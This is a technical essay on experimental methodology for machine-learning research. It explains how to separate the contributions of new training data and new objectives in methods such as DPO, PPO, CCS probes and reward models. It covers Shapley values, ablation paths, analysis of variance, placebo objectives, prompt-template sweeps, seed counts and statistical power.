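A defender of new objectives can reply that the useful data might not exist without them. Burns and colleagues wanted a probe whose answers obeyed the rules of logic, which requires pairs of texts that can't both be true. RePS needed preference pairs, so Wu and colleagues added them to AxBench's data. Reinforcement learning made it normal to train on a model's own fresh responses, and researchers later gave DPO the same advantage. Even if a re-analysis finds that a simpler loss works nearly as well on the new data, the original objective may still have been necessary for creating that data.

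Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously a related argument, that research may progress faster when it is less rigorous. Several readers of their drafts compared research to stochastic gradient descent, which takes quick, noisy steps and tends to reach a solution sooner than a more exact method. The breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But its results were so large, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worthwhile.

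This history is a good reason to value people who propose new objectives, but it doesn't show what a developer should copy today. It also applies only to some cases. ORPO's loss didn't inspire the cleaning of UltraFeedback, and SimPO's loss didn't cause earlier baselines to have poor settings. Even contrast pairs could have been developed without the CCS loss. In 2016, researchers found a direction for gender in word embeddings by taking the top principal component of the differences between paired words such as "she" and "he". Someone could have tried the same on true and false statements, though as far as the published record goes, the work that did so also introduced the loss.

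## How can an experiment divide credit between data and objective?

Four claims in the tally remain untested. A crossed experiment, which trains a model on each pairing of old or new data with old or new loss, could supply the missing runs. If the effects of data and loss are independent, the four scores are enough to calculate how much each contributed to the gain. If they interact, more than one division of the gain is correct, depending on whether the effect of the new data is measured under the old loss or the new one.

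### Adding parts and removing them

Let $S(\text{data}, \text{loss})$ be the score for a combination, so that $S(\text{new}, \text{old})$ comes from the new data and the old loss. The effect of the new data, $D$, and the effect of the new loss, $L$, each have two values:

$$\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{old}} &= S(\text{new},\text{old}) - S(\text{old},\text{old}), & D_{\text{new}} &= S(\text{new},\text{new}) - S(\text{old},\text{new})\\
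L_{\text{old}} &= S(\text{old},\text{new}) - S(\text{old},\text{old}), & L_{\text{new}} &= S(\text{new},\text{new}) - S(\text{new},\text{old})
\end{aligned}$$

$D$ is the effect of the new data, $L$ is the effect of the new objective, and the subscript shows whether the other part is old or new. $D_{\text{old}}$ is therefore the gain from adding the new data to the old method, and $D_{\text{new}}$ is the drop from removing it from the new method. The interaction is $I = D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}}$, which also equals $L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}}$. The total gain is $D_{\text{old}} + L_{\text{old}} + I$.

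The table shows three invented methods, each of which raises a score from 50 to 60.

| | Overlap | No interaction | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, old loss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New data, old loss | 58 | 55.5 | 53 |
| Old data, new loss | 57 | 54.5 | 52 |
| New data, new loss | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Data's credit when added | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Data's credit when removed | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Interaction | −5 | 0 | 5 |

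In the first column, adding each part alone to the baseline gives 8 points for the data and 7 for the loss, a total of 15 for a gain of only 10. Removing each part alone from the full method gives 3 and 2, which leaves half of the gain unexplained. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a reader would conclude from the removals, which are what ablation tables usually report, that neither part matters much, and from the additions that either part is nearly enough. Removal is the right test for a developer who has the new method and wants to simplify it, while addition is the right test for one who has the old method and can make only one change.

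With only two parts, the order affects how much credit each part gets but not which gets more. The data gets one point more credit than the objective in every column, whether one adds or removes parts, because the interaction changes the credit for both by the same amount. With three or more parts, the order can also change the ranking.

Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale used to compare error rates. Suppose the old method gets 40% of answers wrong, either change alone cuts this to 20%, and both together cut it to 10%. In percentage points, the changes interact, because adding one to the old method lowers the error rate by 20 points, while removing it from the combined method raises the rate by only 10. There is no interaction in ratios, because each change halves the error rate whether or not the other is present.

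Switching to ratios doesn't always help. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing power various improvements to language models save. The separate savings multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured saving from all the improvements together was 7.9-fold.

### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every order in which one could add the parts. Two parts have two orders, so

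$$\phi_{\text{data}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{\text{old}} + D_{\text{new}}) = D_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \phi_{\text{loss}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_{\text{old}} + L_{\text{new}}) = L_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The two values always add up to the total gain, and a part that never changes the score gets zero.

The Shapley value is one way to divide the 13.4-point gain in Meng and colleagues' four combinations of DPO, SimPO and preference labels. It averages what each change adds with and without the other. The new labels added 7.9 points with DPO and 9.0 with SimPO, so they get 8.45. Replacing DPO with SimPO added 4.4 points with the old labels and 5.5 with the new ones, so SimPO gets 4.95. Removing the new labels from the combination of both changes loses 9.0 points, and removing SimPO loses 5.5. These losses add up to 1.1 points more than the total gain because the two changes interact,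 and the Shapley value splits that excess equally between them.

Splitting the interaction equally is also a weakness of Shapley values, because it hides whether the gains from data and loss overlap or reinforce each other. All three columns of the invented table have the same Shapley values, 5.5 for the data and 4.5 for the loss, but a developer who can change only the data would gain 8 points in the first column and 3 in the last. Both cases occur in practice. For Gemini's cyberattack probes, either longer training inputs or a new way of pooling tokens fixed most of the problem, while the best HelpSteer2-Preference reward model needed both the new labels and the scaled loss.

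In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) apply the Shapley value to hyperparameters. They also calculate interactions because, as they point out, the Shapley value does not reveal them. When only the data and the objective change, publishing the scores for all four combinations of old and new is simpler and lets readers calculate whichever division they need.

Wever and colleagues also warn that the result depends strongly on the baseline. If the old dataset is unusually bad, any of these formulas will assign a lot of credit to the new data. Gundlach and colleagues found an extreme case, in which progress can look exponential relative to one reference algorithm and nonexistent relative to another.

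### Following one path

Each added part doubles the number of combinations, so a method that changes five things needs 32 runs and one that changes 20 needs over a million. Fawcett and Hoos, in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, developed a procedure that tests fewer combinations, for programs with dozens of settings. It starts from the default settings and tries switching each one to its optimised value. It keeps the switch that helps most, then repeats this with the remaining settings until all are switched. The sequence of versions is called an ablation path. For $p$ changes, the procedure requires at most $p(p+1)/2$ evaluations, which is 15 for five changes and 210 for 20.

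A path can show that most changes on a long list are unnecessary. Automatic tuning changed 21 settings of SPEAR, a program for solving logic problems, but one of those changes produced 99.92% of the improvement.

However, a path follows only one order, and when two parts overlap, the first gets the credit for what they share. In the invented table, the data would always go first, so it would get 8 of the 10 points in the first column and 3 in the last.

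Fawcett and Hoos therefore ran each path in both directions, and in one case the two directions gave different results. They had tuned LPG, a planning program, for a set of travel problems. When they started from the default settings, the two most useful changes produced 86% of the gain. When they started from the optimised settings and undid the least useful changes first, the last two left were a different pair, which produced 88%. Those shares add up to 174%, so the two pairs must account for much of the same gain.

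Linked settings cause another problem. One setting in the second pair has no effect unless the other takes certain values. On the path from the default settings, the method switched these two settings 25th and 26th out of 30. The first switch made almost no difference, and the second cut the average time from 3.38 to 2.05 seconds. Similarly, a loss that works only with its own new data would look useless if it were switched before the data. Fawcett and Hoos suggest switching linked settings together.

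Testing a balanced selection of combinations of changes can take about as much compute as adding the changes one at a time, and it doesn't require choosing an order. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 combinations, each trained with two random seeds. One change was a gate on the attention layers, with other layers narrowed to compensate. Adding it alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, but averaged over the selected combinations, it raised the loss by 0.002, which is within the noise.

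Skipping half of the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. For example, the gate's average effect includes any interaction among all four of the other changes. The best combination may also be among those skipped. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of four components, then had to add the one expected to be best based on the average effects.

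### Ten scores for DPO and PPO

When an experiment includes several datasets, one can ask how much of the variation in scores goes with the data. Ivison and colleagues trained the same starting model on five preference datasets with both DPO and PPO. These are their average scores over all categories of test and their scores on coding:

| Dataset | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
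|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Let $y_{da}$ be the score for dataset $d$ and algorithm $a$, let $\bar y_d$ and $\bar y_a$ be the averages for that dataset and that algorithm, and let $\bar y$ be the average of all ten scores. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits the squared variation into three parts:

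$$\sum_{d,a}(y_{da}-\bar y)^2 = \underbrace{2\sum_d(\bar y_d-\bar y)^2}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{5\sum_a(\bar y_a-\bar y)^2}_{\text{algorithm}} + \underbrace{\sum_{d,a}(y_{da}-\bar y_d-\bar y_a+\bar y)^2}_{\text{interaction}}$$

For the overall scores, $\bar y$ is 58.06. The dataset averages differ from it by −1.06, −2.76, −0.21, 0.49 and 3.54. The squares of these differences sum to 21.56, and doubling that gives 43.11 for the data. DPO averages 57.72 and PPO 58.40, each 0.34 away from $\bar y$, so the figure for the algorithm is $5 \times (0.34^2 + 0.34^2) = 1.16$.

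PPO's lead is 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points on the five datasets, with an average of 0.68. The squared differences from that average add up to 1.03. With two algorithms, the interaction is half that sum, or 0.51.

For coding, the overall mean $\bar y$ is 44.94. The five dataset averages are 44.40, 46.15, 45.05, 42.30 and 46.80, which gives a sum of squares of 24.39 for the data. DPO averages 43.48 and PPO 46.40, which gives 21.32 for the algorithm. PPO's lead over DPO on the five datasets is 4.0, 0.5, 1.7, 6.6 and 1.8, and the variation in that lead gives 11.65 for the interaction.

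| | Overall | Share | Coding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 43.11 | 96% | 24.39 | 43% |
| Algorithm | 1.16 | 3% | 21.32 | 37% |
| Interaction | 0.51 | 1% | 11.65 | 20% |

Both halves of the table cover the same ten models, so the shares differ only because of the test. PPO's gains on coding and losses on truthfulness partly cancel in the overall average, so the average understates how much the choice of algorithm matters for either skill.

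Squaring also exaggerates large effects. On the overall scores, the best dataset beats the worst by 6.3 points and PPO beats DPO by 0.68, a ratio of about nine to one, but the ratio of their sums of squares is 37 to one. Northcott, a philosopher who has written about this practice in biology, argues that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes. The differences in points are more useful than the shares to a developer deciding what to change.

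The shares also depend on which datasets and algorithms the experiment includes. Without Nectar, the coding shares become 38% for the data, 44% for the algorithm and 18% for the interaction. The overall result is less sensitive to dropping datasets, and the data's share is still 91% without the best and worst ones. But adding a third algorithm that scored five points below DPO on every dataset would raise the algorithm's share of the overall variation from 3% to 60%, even though DPO, PPO and the data would be unchanged.

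An average lead can also hide an interaction. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO is 12.1 points ahead. On the other four datasets, PPO is 0.2 points behind on average.

### Interaction or noise?

The 20% share for interaction in coding may be entirely random variation between runs. Each combination of dataset and algorithm was run only once, so the interaction can't be separated from the error term, as the statistician Gelman notes in a similar example. If dataset and algorithm didn't interact, random variation of about 1.7 points between runs could produce the 11.65.

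Ivison and colleagues' other results suggest that variation of this size is possible. More than half of the apparent interaction comes from Nectar, where DPO scored 39.0 on coding after training on a sample of about 61,000 pairs. In a separate run on all 180,000 pairs, it scored 43.2. The larger dataset may have helped, but with StackExchange the score fell from 42.4 on the sample to 39.6 on the larger set. Replacing Nectar's 39.0 with 43.2 would give the algorithm more of the credit than the data, 46% to 40%.

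The usual significance test doesn't solve this problem. A paired t-test on the five datasets treats any variation in PPO's lead as noise, even if PPO really helps more on some datasets than others. For the overall scores, the test gives $t = 3.0$, just above the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level. For coding, PPO's lead is four times as large, but $t$ is only 2.7 because the lead varies more.

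Repeating each run with a different seed measures the noise directly. Before doing this, Sengupta estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, a common workaround that assumes most effects are zero. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, while the repeated runs gave 0.0036. Several small interactions that were indistinguishable from noise under the first estimate appeared again with the second seed.

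### When the loss needs its own data

Some combinations of data and objective can't be tested. The CCS loss needs pairs of opposite statements, so nobody can apply it to single questions, and an experiment can only add the pairs first and the loss second. In Burns and colleagues' main comparison, CCS gained four points. Two came from the pairs, the preprocessing and a simple objective together, and the other two came from the CCS loss. Those last two points are a fair measure of what the loss adds once a developer has the pairs, but no experiment can measure the interaction between the pairs and the loss.

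An experimenter can still remove the logical relation within pairs without changing the data's format. Matching each "Yes" text with the "No" text of a different question would keep every example and let the CCS loss run, but the two texts would no longer have to contradict each other. If accuracy stayed about the same, that relation could hardly be the reason the method worked.

Researchers can sometimes convert a dataset so that it works with both losses. For example, they can turn ratings of two responses into a preference pair, though this discards some information. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem for HelpSteer2-Preference by collecting both ratings and preferences for the same responses.

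On-policy samples are harder to credit to either data or objective, because they are on-policy only for the model generating them. Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run and trained a new copy of the starting model on those batches with the same loss. In the original order, this reproduced the online run, as expected. When they shuffled the batches thoroughly, most of the online run's advantage over ordinary offline training disappeared on three of their four datasets, although the responses and labels were identical. A little shuffling did no harm. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the match between the responses and the model's current state, which a list of examples doesn't capture.

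Saved responses still allow an approximate comparison. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) studies forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. Imitating responses that the starting model had written caused severe forgetting. Imitating responses saved from a reinforcement learning run caused less, though reinforcement learning still did best.

An experiment can also vary freshness by degrees. Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the generator only once every 100 steps was enough to close the whole gap between offline and online DPO on MATH-500. They also kept the responses fresh and changed the loss, either by using every pair of correct and incorrect answers instead of one pair or by mixing in GRPO's loss. Neither change made a substantial difference.

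*RL's Razor* (2025) crosses two features of the algorithms instead of whole algorithms: whether the responses are fresh and whether training also uses bad responses.

| | Good responses only | Good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing responses | SFT | SimPO |
| Fresh responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

Both methods in the bottom row learned the new task with less drift from the starting model than the two in the top row, and the paper finds that drift predicts forgetting. Using bad responses made little difference. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the four methods also differ in other details of their losses and SimPO's bad responses came from another model.

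The objective gets more credit when the outcome is accuracy on the new task. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates only the model's correct answers, on each of three sets of prompts for a counting task. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on every set, even though Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune the settings for rejection sampling and did not tune GRPO. Drawing new answers from the current model for rejection sampling closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on one set.

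Most of the remaining 7.7 points could come from the incorrect answers, which GRPO makes less likely and rejection sampling discards. Discarding an answer is filtering, which is part of data construction, but giving it zero weight in the loss would have the same effect. Whether to credit this part of the gain to the data or the objective is therefore a matter of convention.

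## Which controls rule out tuning, templates and chance?

Giving each method its own search for good settings rules out unequal tuning, testing every model with several wordings rules out a lucky template, and running enough independent seeds rules out chance. None of these controls can replace another. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on classifiers that recognise unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds for each. Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, much more than the variation between seeds would explain. But both methods used preset learning rates. Compared with the best rates found in a later search, these lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. That 3.2-point difference is larger than the lead, so unequal tuning could account for the whole result, and running more seeds would not have corrected it.

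### Equal tuning

Equal tuning means giving every method the same number of trials over a range of settings that suits it. A shared range can be unfair because a new loss or architecture changes the curvature of the training loss, and the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the largest curvature. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.000006 to 0.00001 for ORPO and ASFT when training directly from a base model, but rates about ten times lower when training from an SFT model.

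In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA and its variants presented results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately. The best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, and at those rates all ten methods performed within 1–2% of one another. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that many variants beat LoRA at low learning rates, but LoRA's best score was higher than most of theirs.

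A single best score hides how much searching it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each search budget. Suppose researchers try $B$ random settings and sort the scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(B)}$. The expected best score from $n$ trials is then

$$\hat V_n = \sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\left(\tfrac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right] v_{(j)}$$

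The bracket is the chance that $v_{(j)}$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn with replacement. Because the same run can come up twice, this estimate is too low on average, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. Drawing without replacement removes the bias:

$$\hat U_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_{(j)}$$

Suppose five random settings give one loss scores of 22, 23, 24, 24 and 25, and give a more sensitive loss 10, 14, 20, 26 and 28. The unbiased formula gives these expected best scores:

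| Trials | Steady loss | Sensitive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

A developer who can run only one trial should choose the steady loss, and one who can run three should choose the sensitive loss. With five trials, the biased formula would give 24.7 and 26.8, which understates the sensitive loss's lead.

These curves need a lot of data. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of text classifiers. In one sample the second classifier eventually overtook the first, and in the other it never did. At 80% confidence, the confidence bands they developed for the curves need about 6.25 random trials per method for every step of the budget, so comparing two methods at a budget of 12 trials would take about 75 runs of each.

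The choice of search range can still mislead, because a method looks easy to tune if its range is narrow, and researchers already know good ranges for familiar methods. Dodge and colleagues accept that equal trial counts may not make a comparison fair. If the method with fewer trials wins, giving it more trials wouldn't reverse the result. But if the method with more trials wins, the cause could be either the method or the larger search.

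Both formulas assume random search. Researchers who use a grid can publish every score and extend the grid if the best setting lies at its edge.

### Simple methods on the new data

This control tests whether the new data would have been enough to produce the gain with an ordinary objective. The simple baseline is the difference in means or the top principal component for probes and steering vectors, the plain Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, and either DPO or SFT on the chosen responses alone for preference training.

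A near-tie counts against the new objective only if the test could have shown a difference. If two probes both score at chance, or both score near 100%, we learn little about their losses. The simple method may also fail for a minor reason, such as a badly placed threshold, so it needs the same tuning as the new one.

### Placebo objectives

A placebo objective replaces the real labels or rewards with uninformative ones, such as random rewards in maths or random tags for probes. Any gain that remains must come from something other than the information in the labels or rewards. The placebo should ideally differ from the real objective only in that information, but rewards assigned by coin flip may also change how often the model is updated. A group of responses gives GRPO no training signal if they all get the same reward. With eight responses to a prompt, this happens in fewer than 1% of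 groups under coin-flip rewards, but in about 43% of groups under correct rewards if each response has a 90% chance of being correct. The coin flip then updates the model on more prompts than the correct reward does. Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to the same prompt would fix this, because each group would keep its number of rewarded responses.

In preference training, the equivalent is to swap the chosen and rejected responses at random, with a probability of one half for each pair. What remains depends on the loss. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two responses' DPO scores, the average loss over both orders is

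$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

With random labels, DPO's expected loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, where training starts. DPO may memorise some of the labels, but on average they don't push the model in either direction. ORPO's loss also includes SFT on whichever response is labelled "chosen", so random labels train the model to imitate a mixture of good and bad responses. If the model improved, the SFT term could explain it.

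To make a placebo steering vector, researchers flip the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. The differences mostly cancel, so with 250 pairs the average is only about a sixteenth as long as a typical difference. Researchers need to scale the placebo to the length of the real vector, or it will look harmless just because it is short.

Comparing an objective with a placebo can underestimate or overestimate the real objective's benefit. A placebo that still carries information, such as a reward for length, can make the real objective look worse than it is. Random objectives can also produce widely varying results, so the placebo needs as many seeds as the real objective and the same rule for choosing which run to report.

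### Template sweeps

A template sweep tests every method, and the model before training, with several prompt wordings. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained 7B maths model averaged 0.0%, 26.5% or 38.2% on five tests, depending on how they presented the question. It scored highest with the bare question, so a model's official template isn't always a safe default. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) kept the content of its maths prompts fixed and found that adding the chat template lowered accuracy for all six models.

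If the template affects only evaluation, researchers can test many wordings without retraining. They can then report two scores for each method: the average over all the wordings, which suits a user who won't test any, and the score with that method's best wording, chosen on separate questions. Choosing a wording for the new method alone is another form of unequal tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tried about 40 wordings per task on embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. It found that a developer who optimised only their own model's prompt could move it several places in the ranking.

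Some of the apparent effect of wording comes from rigid scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scoring was based on the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On competition maths, where a program already recognised equivalent answers, the correlation was 0.96 with either kind of scoring.

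But a language model used as a judge has its own template. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges five wordings of the same instructions and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.89 when one prompt was repeated, and 0.80 for human annotators who saw the different wordings. The judges' agreement across wordings averaged 0.69 on whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 on whether it was correct and 0.28 on the quality of open-ended answers. In some settings, a new wording reversed the ranking of the models.

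Hua and colleagues changed the wording of the questions and asked the judge only whether each answer matched the correct one, so the two findings are compatible. Win rates in preference training are closer to the open-ended case, so a small lead also needs to be checked under different wordings of the judge's instructions. Running all five wordings costs five times as much, but Subasic and colleagues used the extra wordings selectively and got 86% of the improvement in robustness for about twice the original cost.

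### Preprocessing, other models and overlap

Removing a preprocessing step from the new method shows whether the method needs it. Adding the step to the old method is usually more informative, because it shows whether the new objective improves results when both methods use the step. Removing a step can also make the tuned hyperparameters unsuitable. For example, if the step divided all activations by ten, removing it would multiply a linear probe's gradient by ten for the same prediction error. Under plain gradient descent, each update would then change the probe's output by 100 times as much, so the learning rate would need a new search.

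Testing on a second model family rules out the possibility that a gain depends on behaviour specific to one family, such as Qwen's use of Python in maths answers. Testing on a second size shows whether the gain holds in larger models. Either test should repeat the tuning and the untrained baseline as well as the final run, and is easiest to interpret when only the model changes. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated their chat experiments on Mistral 7B with the same training procedure and data, which directly tests the effect of the model family. Their Qwen experiments also changed the task to maths. Because more things differ, agreement there is stronger support, but a failure would have been hard to explain. Models with different names can also share a teacher or training data, which makes them less independent than they appear.

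Researchers can search the training data for test questions and retrain without the matches, as with the Skywork reward models, but this can't reveal overlap in a base model's undisclosed pretraining data. Asking the model to complete test questions gives some evidence about that overlap, and testing it on questions written after its release gives more. Researchers should check both the old and new datasets, since overlap could give either an unfair advantage. Overlap matters less when two objectives are compared using the same training examples, but it can still favour the objective that leads to more memorisation.

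### Seeds and statistical power

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Li compared 19 losses with DPO using five seeds each, and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19, which gives 0.0026. With equal spread $s$ in both groups, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\text{difference in means}}{s\sqrt{2/5}}$$

With ten scores in total, $t$ has to exceed about 4.3 to pass that threshold, so the observed difference must be at least $2.7s$. DPO's reported standard deviation was 2.27 points, so a loss would have to beat DPO by about 6.2 points.

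If the real advantage were six points, chance would push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. The table shows how large a real difference must be to have an 80% chance of being detected, assuming that standard deviation.

| Seeds per method | One planned comparison (threshold 0.05) | 19 comparisons (threshold 0.0026) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |
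| 20 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |

Li's paper states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1.0 point. The actual power is below 1%. The paper also equates 1.0 point with 0.8 standard deviations, but for DPO, 0.8 standard deviations is 1.8 points.

Finding no significant winner therefore doesn't rule out a real effect. If ORPO's observed lead of 4.1 points were its true advantage, this design would detect it only about one time in five. After the same correction for 19 comparisons, the confidence interval for that lead is roughly −2 to 10 points, which includes both no benefit and a very large one. Publishing such intervals would prevent much of the confusion between a nonsignificant result and no effect.

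More seeds would have been affordable here. Detecting a one-point difference at the 0.0026 threshold would take about 155 seeds per loss, or 3,100 runs. Li's whole project cost about $705, and at the same cost per run for training and evaluation, the larger experiment would cost roughly $5,200. For bigger models, running enough seeds can be impractical. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model and found that results varied more between seeds than they did with any change to the data or training recipe. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed.

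All of this assumes that different seeds produce independent runs, and many of Li's didn't. PyTorch's tool for ordering training examples uses a seed of zero by default, and Li's code never passed it the run's seed, so those runs used the same order. In the main comparison at 1.5B, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds, so the three runs amounted to a single result. With the bug fixed, DPO averaged 49.08%, and SimPO fell from 43.44% to 38.67%.

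The bug also casts doubt on the 2.27 points. The 12 losses whose final training loss never changed between seeds still show some spread in accuracy. Identical models that always choose the most likely next token should score the same, and Li doesn't explain why the scores differ. The three corrected DPO runs have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points by the usual formula (Li reports 0.61, dividing by three instead of two). With that much spread, five seeds could reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points at Li's threshold, which is still well above one point. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.7 points.

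Researchers can catch this kind of bug by comparing final weights, or at least final training losses, across seeds. A standard deviation of exactly zero is an obvious warning. Seeds can also have no effect during evaluation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists three seeds for its tests but explains that they only labeled the runs, because the models weren't sampling at random. Even with random sampling, repeated tests of one trained model can't show how much the result would change after retraining.

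### A minimum set of controls

The smallest useful set of controls depends on the method. The cost estimates below are rough and assume that the new method and its data already exist.

| Family | Minimum controls | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Difference in means and logistic regression on the same examples; random or shortcut labels; same preprocessing for all; a second wording and model | Minutes to hours per model, once activations are saved |
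| Reward models | Plain Bradley-Terry on the new pairs; separate learning-rate search for each loss; overlap check; a second base model | 10 to 30 training runs |
| Preference training and reinforcement learning | Old and new data crossed with old and new objective; separate tuning; shuffled labels or rewards; untrained model with every template; about ten working seeds | About 90 runs for the crossed part, plus the placebo |
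| Steering | Difference in means on the same pairs; sign-flipped vector of equal length; separate strength search for each method; reworded prompts and judge | Hours to days, mostly for generating and judging text |

The 90 runs in the third row come from four combinations of data and objective, with 12 settings and ten final seeds for each. Li's 7B LoRA runs took about 5.8 GPU-hours each, so 90 of them would cost around $1,600 at $3 per GPU-hour, before evaluation. Reinforcement learning is more expensive. At 1.5B, one of Li's reinforcement learning runs took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO.

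Existing checklists mostly require researchers to describe what they did. Dodge and colleagues proposed one that extends a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required with every submission in 2019. Its items include the range of settings searched, the number of trials and the expected validation score. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search range. Researchers could satisfy every item on the proposed checklist without running the old loss on the new data.

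Reviewers can ask for missing runs, and the evidence suggests that this works. *AblationBench* sampled 50 conference submissions for which reviewers had proposed ablations and found that the researchers accepted the suggestions as valid and added them in 41. Language models are less reliable at planning ablations. The best system tested, built on GPT-5.4, found 45% of the reference ablations, and it scored 0.43 on planning from a paper's method section, compared with 0.66 for PhD students. Newer models may do better. The models were much better at suggesting which component to remove than what to replace it with, and the changes they did suggest were often just different hyperparameter values. Replacing a new loss with the old one is the kind of change they tended to miss.
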